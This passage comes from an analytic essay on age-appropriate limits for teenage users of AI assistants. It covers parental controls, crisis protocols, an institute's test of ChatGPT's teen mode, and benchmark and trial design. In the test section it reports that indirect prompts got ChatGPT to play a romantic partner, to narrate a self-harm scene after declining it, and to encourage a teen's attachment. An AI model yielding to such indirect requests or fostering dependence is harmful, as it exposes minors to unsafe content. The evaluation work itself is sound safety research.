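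The law sometimes takes a similar view. In the Gillick case of 1985, the House of Lords ruled that doctors in England and Wales may give contraceptive advice and treatment to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent if she understands what is involved. Other places have different rules, so the assistant shouldn't promise her confidentiality.

### Thirteen or seventeen?

A single set of rules for everyone under 18 is easy to understand and follow. It also gives a 15-year-old no reason to claim to be 17. But it treats a teenager who may soon live alone like a child who has just started secondary school. Older teenagers are also more likely than younger ones to see safety rules as interference.

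The draft would loosen a limit with age if the reason for it is that younger teenagers have less experience or judgment. A 13-year-old who asks about drinking at a party might get help refusing a drink and getting home. A 17-year-old could also get advice on how alcohol affects people of different sizes and why mixing drinks makes it hard to keep track of how much they've had. Limits that exist for other reasons would stay the same. It is no more suitable for an assistant to play a romantic partner to a 17-year-old than to a 13-year-old, and a starvation diet is dangerous at both ages.

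Two age bands, 13 to 15 and 16 to 17, would probably be enough. Driscoll and colleagues suggest storing a general developmental stage instead of a child's exact date of birth, which would also protect privacy. Any boundary will be unfair to some mature 15-year-olds, so the assistant should give some weight to a good explanation from the user in either band.

### When the assistant doesn't know the user's age

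Companies that predict users' ages usually assign a whole account to a teen or adult version, and some predictions are wrong. Asking everyone for proof of age would reduce these mistakes, but people would have to hand over documents or a photo of their face before asking an embarrassing question.

The assistant could avoid much of this problem by considering age separately for each request. Most answers, including the one about contraception, are suitable for both a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old. Where the facts depend on age, the assistant can give them for each age group, which a practitioner suggested to Cha and colleagues as an alternative to asking "how old are you?" For example, it can list the working hours allowed at 14 and at 16.

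This leaves a smaller group of requests, such as those for erotic fiction, that an assistant may answer for adults but not for minors. For these, the assistant should apply the teenage limit, say that it is doing so because it is unsure of the user's age, and explain how an adult can get the limit lifted.

### Parents' settings and the teenager's privacy

Parents have a strong claim to some oversight because they are responsible for their children, and many don't know that their children use AI. Driscoll and colleagues cite an American survey in which 64% of parents were unaware that their teenager had used generative AI.

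Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents, of whom 20 wanted alerts about worrying activity and 13 wanted complete transcripts in at least some cases. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often. The information parents wanted to see depended more on the child than on the topic, while the replies they wanted from the chatbot varied from one exchange to the next. This suggests that a family could choose one level of oversight for each child, but that no simple content setting would produce the replies parents want.

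The case for privacy is also strong. Teenagers who expect their parents to read everything may stop asking for help. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognizes children's rights to privacy and to seek information, and asks parents to guide them in keeping with their "evolving capacities". Reading transcripts can also mislead parents. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, found that parents notice the uses that leave an obvious trace. Parents talked most about romantic and sexual chats, which stand out in a log. A father who skims his son's chats may notice a flirtatious line but miss signs that his son has been lonely for a month. The teenagers were no less aware of risks than the parents.

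Driscoll and colleagues argue for privacy by default. Parents who want more access would have to give a purpose and a time limit, and both parent and child could see who has access to what, why and for how long. Their interviews can't show whether this would work, because they spoke to no children and used only short, invented exchanges.

The draft adopts their proposal for everyone aged 13 and over, with these rules:

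- Parents can set study hours and quiet hours, and can turn off optional features such as fictional role-play.
- Parents can't block health information or help for someone in danger.
- Parents get alerts about serious and immediate danger, but not about topics such as sex or religion.
- The teenager can see every setting and knows in advance what triggers an alert.
- An alert goes to another trusted adult or service if the parent may be the source of the danger.

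Suppose a mother gets an alert that her 14-year-old daughter may be harming herself. She could ask for weekly summaries for a month to check that her daughter is getting help. Her daughter would know about the summaries, and they would stop after the month unless both agreed to continue.

Some parents will think these rules give a company too much power over their family, and for a cautious 13-year-old with attentive parents they may be right. But the company can't tell from a settings page which homes are safe, and giving parents full transcripts would harm a girl whose father is violent far more than it would help most families.

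### Emergencies

In an emergency, the assistant should follow fixed steps even if the user objects. *SAFE-Teen* examined the reasoning that some chatbots produced before they replied. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning didn't mention a risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but left out necessary actions, and 14% when it included every necessary action. The cases with complete plans may have been easier, but the gap suggests that developers should give the assistant a list of steps instead of just telling it to watch for danger.

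When a chatbot noticed a risk but skipped a step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had declined help. Respecting a refusal is normally good autonomy support, but it can be fatal when someone is suicidal. The draft therefore fixes these steps for a possible suicide risk:

1. Express concern and ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide or has already done something to hurt themselves.
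2. If the danger is immediate, give the local emergency number. Otherwise, give a crisis line.
3. Ask who could be with them now, without assuming that a parent is safe.
4. Ask whether they have anything nearby that they could use to hurt themselves, and encourage them to move away from it.
5. If they decline any of this, keep talking and come back to it.

The steps largely follow clinical guidance on checking intent, access to means, recent injuries and available support. For example, if a student says he failed a test and then asks where to find high bridges, the assistant should withhold the locations and ask about suicide, without first asking whether he has a harmless reason for the question.

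A fixed protocol has two drawbacks. A teenager who says "this homework is killing me" doesn't need a crisis line, and repeated false alarms may teach her to avoid the subject. A scripted reply can also feel like a rejection to a teenager who is in crisis. The assistant can reduce both problems by asking one direct question when the signs of crisis are weak, and by following fixed steps without fixed wording.

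Honesty is harder to reconcile with getting a child help quickly. One practitioner told Cha and colleagues that children would probably be scared away from asking for help if they were told that school staff must report abuse. The assistant doesn't have to start with the reporting requirement, but if a boy asks whether his teacher will keep a secret, it has to answer truthfully. It can then explain what usually happens after a report and help him decide whom to tell first.

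## How can one tell whether an assistant sets limits well?

A company can publish good rules for its assistant without knowing whether the assistant follows them, let alone whether they help anyone. Many tests check only whether an assistant declines the requests it should. A good assistant also has to answer all other requests, keep a limit when a teenager pushes back, and explain the limit without shaming the teenager.

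### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

*ChatGPT for Teens*, published by the Youth AI Safety Institute in October 2026, is one of the largest public tests of an assistant for teenagers. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that advises families about media. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, mostly on accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds. They ran about half of the prompts before OpenAI launched the teen version of ChatGPT in August and half after. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

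The most important part of the test used 390 prompts about mental health. Three psychiatrists decided beforehand that replies to 201 of them should include a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers ran the same prompts before and after the launch on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply included (201 prompts) | Before | After |
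|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT therefore missed just over one in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted. But advice to tell a trusted adult didn't count as a referral, so some of the replies counted as misses probably urged the teenager to talk to her mother or a teacher. For a 13-year-old, that is often a sensible first step unless she is in immediate danger.

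The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. With two independent sets of 201 replies, a difference would have to be about eight points to be statistically significant. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, and on prompts about depression the referral rate fell from 63% to 3%.

The teen mode may not have caused these changes. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on August 6, after the institute had run some or most of its first round, so the comparison mixes the new settings with a new model. The institute acknowledges that it can't separate their effects.

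The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* requires an assistant to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures for the most severe harms, because a single miss can be fatal. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that have lost touch with reality. On suicide and self-harm, it gave some resource 88% of the time, both before and after the launch.

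An assistant could meet a threshold for misses alone by giving everyone a hotline number. ChatGPT supplied a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists thought that none of them needed one. The institute doesn't count an unnecessary referral as a failure in itself, but it warns that teenagers may stop reading referrals that appear too often. It would be better to set a second threshold for unnecessary referrals.

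The institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the content of the crisis replies to be sound. The replies had also become about half as long, which should help a frightened reader. But they had become harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on matched prompts. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a prompt that warranted a referral also contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but only 13% did afterward.

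### Which protections held up

ChatGPT mostly kept to the clearest prohibitions in OpenAI's rules. It refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in the institute's set, and it generally declined to provide methods of self-harm, plans for restricting food, or help hiding self-harm.

Testers got further with indirect requests than with direct ones. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you" but played the role of a partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?" When testers proposed a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT declined in one sentence and began narrating the scene in the next. A scoring system that checked only for refusal wording would have counted that response as a success.

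ChatGPT's friend-like talk hardly changed after the launch. The institute ran 168 prompts about development and relationships on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and many replies were almost word for word the same as before. ChatGPT said it had a favorite color, agreed to talk all night (with a note about sleep), and told a teenager whose friends were worried about her chatbot use, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but seldom when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

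The institute counts phrases such as "that sounds upsetting" and "I'm glad you told me" as implying that the assistant has an inner life, which seems too strict. "I'm glad" does suggest a feeling, but "that sounds upsetting" is about the teenager and shows that the assistant has understood what she wrote. Penalizing both equally would push developers toward cold replies.

Study Mode worked for students who chose to use it. But a new pop-up offered a "Show me the answer" button, and students could delete a tag at the start of a message to leave the Study Hours their parents had set. With Study Mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of them before the launch. Students can ignore the reminder, so it isn't a limit.

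Parental alerts did worst. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's and, for up to an hour, played four invented teenagers who openly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. These conversations triggered no alerts, and the much longer main test triggered four. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while the two after the launch arrived within an hour.

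The institute infers that alerts depend on weeks of worrying history and not on how serious a message is, but four alerts are weak evidence for that. A better test would send the same disclosure from several accounts with weeks of ordinary homework questions and several with weeks of distress.

### OpenAI's reply and the institute's funding

Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI disputes the results. The company says that an account link takes several hours to become active and that much of the alert testing took place before then. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI specified and others for longer. The objection weakens the finding but does not refute it, because the accounts linked for longer got no alerts either.

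OpenAI has a stronger objection to the test of age prediction. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talked about middle school and sometimes gave their age as 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version during the seven-day test. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short. Two weeks is still a long time for a 13-year-old to wait after giving her age, although OpenAI says it applies some extra protections in the meantime.

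The two sides agree that students can leave Study Hours. OpenAI confirmed that it allows this deliberately, after consulting teenagers and education experts. The two sides disagree about whether a parent who sets Study Hours would expect it to keep students from leaving.

OpenAI also pointed to its own data, in which ChatGPT displayed hotline information to under-18s more often during the period. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the institute measured the share of serious disclosures that got a referral, which can't be calculated from a count of displays. The count could rise because more teenagers were in distress, or because ChatGPT offered hotlines to people asking about ADHD.

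Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from companies it rates. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), and Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the institute's funders. The institute's harsh verdict on OpenAI is some evidence of independence, but Anthropic, another funder, competes with OpenAI. The institute says it alone controls its findings, and it let OpenAI check a draft only for factual errors. The best protection against bias would be for a group with different funders to repeat the test.

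OpenAI's competitors have these problems too. Common Sense Media (2025) worked with a Stanford laboratory to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and concluded that all four consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions common among young people.

### OpenAI's own tests

In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing test results for under-18s in the system card (a safety report released with a new model) for an update to its GPT-5.6 models. The tests use difficult examples from real conversations. The table compares the previous default model with the new one, GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). A perfect score is 1.

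| Category | Previous model (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |

OpenAI describes gains in some categories but says no differences were statistically significant. It doesn't give the number of examples. The eating-disorder score rose from 0.635 to 0.808, which in a simple comparison would be significant with more than about 50 examples per model, so that set may be small.

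OpenAI's self-harm score of 0.987 can't be compared directly with the institute's 88%. OpenAI mainly checks that a reply contains nothing its policies forbid, while the institute checks that it includes help. A reply that only sympathized with a suicidal 15-year-old could do well on OpenAI's test but would fail the institute's.

The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains again in eating disorders and age-restricted activities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, and that it adds fewer judgmental caveats. Safety and over-refusal are the right two things to measure together, and the finding on caveats gives a little information about manner. But OpenAI reports these results for users in general and not for teenagers, who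 face stricter rules and so have more to lose from over-refusal.

### Benchmarks for minors

Researchers outside the companies have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts that anyone can run on any model. The early ones mostly reward refusing. *MinorBench* (2025) has 299 prompts that a chatbot for children should decline. It reports the percentage that six models refused under four sets of background instructions and counts higher percentages as better, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

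Jiao and Afroogh (2025), in *Safe-Child-LLM*, assembled 200 prompts designed to provoke bad replies, split between two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. People labeled the replies and graded refusals from 0 to 5, which gives more detail than a yes or no. Jiao and Afroogh found serious safety failures among the leading models of the time.

More recent benchmarks test for subtler problems. *CAREBench* (2026) includes cases of minors relying too heavily on an AI, and models still had trouble with prompts about relationships and dependence. But every prompt still calls for the model to decline or redirect, so the benchmark can't detect over-refusal.

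*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) describes KIDBench, the broadest of these benchmarks. KIDBench covers children aged 7 to 11 and scores replies from 1 to 5 using criteria from developmental psychology. Hints that the user was a child raised scores by 9% to 47%, depending on the model, and stating the age raised them by a further 10% to 30%. Much of the failure therefore comes from models not being told, or not detecting, that the user is a child. But the results may not apply to 16-year-olds, who want different things from an assistant and dislike being addressed like nine-year-olds.

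| Benchmark | Test material | Over-refusal | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MinorBench* | 299 single prompts | No | No |
| *Safe-Child-LLM* | 200 single prompts | No | Partly, through graded refusals |
| *LLM Safety for Children* | Simulated conversations | Partly, through total refusals | No |
| KIDBench | Single prompts and simulated conversations | No separate score | Partly, through its criteria |
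| *CAREBench* | Single prompts | No | Partly, through redirection |

*LLM Safety for Children* (2025) comes closest to measuring both kinds of error. It reports the percentage of conversations in which a model gave at least one harmful reply and the percentage in which it refused. Meta's Llama models were the safest of the six tested and refused often, yet one of them gave a harmful reply in 29.6% of conversations. But a reader can't tell whether the models refused too often without knowing which refusals were necessary.

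### Two kinds of error

Suppose a tester has 400 requests from teenagers, of which 200 need a limit and 200 don't. The first group might include a request for a starvation diet, and the second a question about what to eat before a race. Two hypothetical systems give these results.

| | Declines, limit needed | Declines, no limit needed | Total declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 190 of 200 (95%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 270 of 400 (67.5%) |
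| System B | 180 of 200 (90%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) |

B handles 370 of the 400 requests correctly, compared with 310 for A. A would still rank higher on a benchmark containing only the first 200 requests, or if the tester used the total refusal rate as a measure of safety.

The gap is larger in ordinary use, where few requests need a limit. If 100 of every 10,000 do, A declines 95 of them and B declines 90. Of the other 9,900, A needlessly declines 3,960 and B declines 495. A therefore correctly declines five more requests than B but needlessly declines 3,465 more, or 693 needless refusals for each extra correct one. A company might accept that ratio for requests that could lead to a death, but it clearly shouldn't for requests for a finished essay on *Macbeth*, so testers should report the two rates separately for each kind of request.

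Small test sets also make results look more certain than they are. If a system declines a share p of n requests, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for its true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval for A's 190 out of 200 runs from about 91.0% to 97.3%, and the interval for B's 180 runs from about 85.1% to 93.4%. The intervals overlap, and A's lead in catching dangerous requests isn't quite statistically significant. B's lead in answering harmless ones is far too large to be due to chance.

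This also affects the institute's threshold. A system that scores exactly 95% on 200 prompts may really detect only 91% of crises. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, a tester would need 59 detections in a row, or a larger sample with a few misses.

### Twenty requests in a row

A teenager who wants something usually asks more than once. If an assistant keeps a limit on 97% of requests, and each request is independent, it has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of keeping the limit through 20 requests. To have a 95% chance, it would have to keep the limit on about 99.7% of requests.

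Real requests aren't independent. If the assistant always keeps 97% of its limits and always drops the other 3%, then 97% of limits survive 20 requests. If each refusal makes the next one less likely, because the user learns what to say, then fewer survive than the 54% expected with independent requests. A test with one request per conversation gives 97% in all three cases.

Tests with longer conversations suggest that the difference matters. In KIDBench, the quality of replies dropped by as much as 0.96 points on the five-point scale during simulated conversations. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT became less safe in long conversations. In OpenAI's tests with simulated users who adapt to the model's replies, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, compared with 0.967 for its predecessor. OpenAI did not see a corresponding increase in bad replies when it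 tried the model with real users, and is investigating why.

It also matters whether testers count messages or conversations. OpenAI reports the share of the assistant's messages that are acceptable, while *LLM Safety for Children* reports the share of conversations with any harmful reply. On OpenAI's emotional-reliance test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 per message. If errors were independent, only 45% of conversations with 20 assistant messages would have no errors. The test is deliberately hard, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but a parent would want to know the figure per conversation.

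### Scoring structure and manner separately

The Spanish research on indulgent parents shows what can go wrong when one scale combines clear rules with scolding. Tests of assistants could repeat the mistake by giving each reply a single quality score. A warm reply that dropped the limit and a cold reply that kept it might both get three out of five, although developers would need to fix opposite problems.

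Testers could instead give each system two sets of scores. For structure, they would record whether the assistant:

- declines what it should and answers what it should;
- states the limit, including anything it has left out;
- gives the same answer to the same request in different words, or on a different day;
- holds the limit under repetition, but changes it when the user supplies a fact that matters.

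To assess manner, raters would record whether the assistant gives a true reason, responds to what the user wanted, offers something useful, and avoids shame, threats, lectures and claims of affection. Claims of affection need their own item because otherwise an assistant could make up for a missing explanation by telling a 14-year-old how much it cares.

Testing the last item on structure takes pairs of conversations. In one, the user says "please" for the fifth time. In the other, she explains that her teacher has asked the class to compare two AI essays. The system should refuse in the first and give way in the second, because giving way in both would show that it has no structure, and refusing in both would show that it ignores the user's reasons. Existing benchmarks for minors don't seem to include such pairs.

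Testers could check whether structure and manner are separate by correlating the two scores across many systems. If the scores rise and fall together almost perfectly, one score would be enough. Grolnick and her colleagues scored the two separately in families and found them independent, but they may be correlated in AI systems, since a company that trains its model carefully may do well on both.

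### Who should judge the replies?

Clinicians should judge whether a reply to a suicidal teenager is safe, but they are less reliable at telling whether it sounds like a lecture. Teenagers should therefore rate the assistant's manner themselves, answering questions such as "Did this make you feel stupid?" and "Why did the assistant say no?" The second answer can be checked against the reason the assistant gave, so it tests whether the teenager understood the explanation.

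Teenagers' ratings shouldn't decide where the limits are, since a popular reply isn't always safe. Researchers also shouldn't show teenagers the most disturbing replies, so only adults could rate those.

Different people must also be able to reach the same judgment. At least three experts scored each prompt in the institute's mental health test, but the institute didn't calculate how far its raters agreed. Simple percentages can mislead here. Suppose two raters read 100 refusals, and each marks ten as shaming, but only five are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100. By chance alone, they would agree on 82, because both call most refusals fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

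κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.44, the raters probably disagree about what counts as shaming, and the testers should write clearer definitions before scoring more replies.

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, many testers use another language model as the judge. OpenAI did this in its test of unhealthy attachment, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, and KIDBench does too. *MinorBench* used Claude 3.5 Haiku to decide whether each model had refused, including Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Recognizing a refusal is fairly easy, so this may have had little effect on the results. Recognizing a subtle guilt trip is harder, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* warns that a judge may have the same blind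 spot as the model it scores.

Even a good judge gives misleading results when problems are rare. Suppose 2% of refusals are shaming, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the acceptable ones. It will flag 6.7% of all refusals, and nearly three-quarters of those flags will be wrong. Testers can correct this rate by having people check a random sample of refusals. The sample has to include refusals the judge passed, because some of them may be shaming ones it missed.

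Tests should also cover the languages teenagers use. Arif and colleagues found uneven safety across languages and countries, but *CAREBench* is only in English and the institute used only accounts in the San Francisco area. An average can hide a serious failure, since an assistant that keeps every limit in nine languages but only half of them in a tenth still averages 95%. Native speakers should write and rate the prompts, because a literal translation may miss the slang a 14-year-old would use for drugs, and a sentence that is polite in English can be rude in Korean.

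### Good replies and good outcomes

All these tests measure what an assistant writes, not whether a teenager is better off afterward. She may close the window without calling the hotline it recommends, or get the diet from another chatbot five minutes after a kind, honest refusal. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers couldn't see these outcomes because they were adults posing as teenagers. The institute acknowledges that a researcher with a test account is not the same as a teenager who uses the product in her daily life.

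Companies can see a little more in their logs, but logs are easy to misread. If users stop repeating a request after a new kind of refusal, they may have accepted the reason or given up on the assistant. If teenagers who receive explanations do better at school, it may be because teenagers who ask politely tend both to get explanations and to do well at school.

### A trial of two ways to set limits

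A randomized trial would deal with the second problem as the trials of parent training did. Researchers could recruit teenagers aged 13 to 17 who already use an assistant and randomly assign them to versions that differ only in how they set limits. One version would decline briefly and politely. The other would decline the same requests but also give a true reason, respond to what the user wanted and offer another way to help.

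The trial should run for at least a month, because attachment grew over four weeks in the British study of friendlier chatbots. Researchers should follow up a few months later. The trial could measure four outcomes.

| Outcome | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Returning to the request | Chat logs, and a confidential survey about using other chatbots |
| Seeking help offline | Monthly reports of talking to a parent, friend, teacher or counselor about a problem |
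| Dependence | Distress when the assistant is unavailable, and choosing it over friends |
| Learning | A test of schoolwork without the assistant |

Researchers should choose one of these as the main outcome before they start. If they test four independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a difference of d standard deviations, the number needed in each group is

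n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power). For d = 0.2 this gives about 393 per group. An effect that size would put about 58 of every 100 teenagers with the better version ahead of the typical teenager with the other. If a fifth of the participants drop out, researchers need to recruit 492 per group. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 1,570 per group.

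A slightly more complicated trial could also test structure. Researchers would combine each of the two styles of refusal with each of two homework rules. Under the first rule, the assistant would announce at the start of each project that it won't write the final draft, and keep to that. Under the second, it would suggest guided study but let the student skip it, much as ChatGPT now does. With 197 people in each of the four groups, each comparison would still have about 394 people on each side. That would be too few to tell whether the combination does more than the two parts added together, as Baumrind believed it did for parents. Detecting an extra effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about four times as many people.

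Friends may compare their assistants, and some will work out which version they have. Assigning whole schools or classes to the same version would reduce this, but classmates resemble one another, so each adds less information. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates, researchers would need 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as many teenagers, or about 865 per group for the basic trial.

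### Ethical constraints

No group in the trial should lose a protection that matters for safety, so emergency steps, referrals and the bans on dangerous advice and romantic role-play would have to be the same for everyone. The trial could compare different ways of refusing to provide a starvation diet, but not refusing with providing one. It also couldn't include an assistant that shames teenagers or says it loves them, because researchers already have reason to expect harm. Evidence about those styles will have to come from short, imagined conversations or from products that already use them.

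Researchers would need permission from a parent and agreement from the teenager, and either could withdraw at any time. Requiring a parent's permission will exclude many of the teenagers who most need a good assistant, such as those who are afraid of their parents. In some places an ethics committee can waive the requirement, but a waiver would be hard to justify for a month-long trial involving private conversations. Excluding teenagers who are in crisis would be safer for them, but the results might not apply to them either.

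The chat logs would contain some of teenagers' most private writing. Participants should know who can read the logs and when the researchers would call someone outside the study. The company shouldn't use the logs to train models or sell subscriptions, and researchers outside the company should control the analysis and publish it whatever the results. An independent board should watch for harm and be able to stop the trial early.

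Companies already run experiments on how chatbots treat children, though some people will object to any such experiment. In the institute's test, one tester posed as a teenager who hadn't slept for four days and was hearing voices. The tester got a message asking which of two versions of ChatGPT's reply was better. A trial with consent, a safety board and published results would be considerably better than that.
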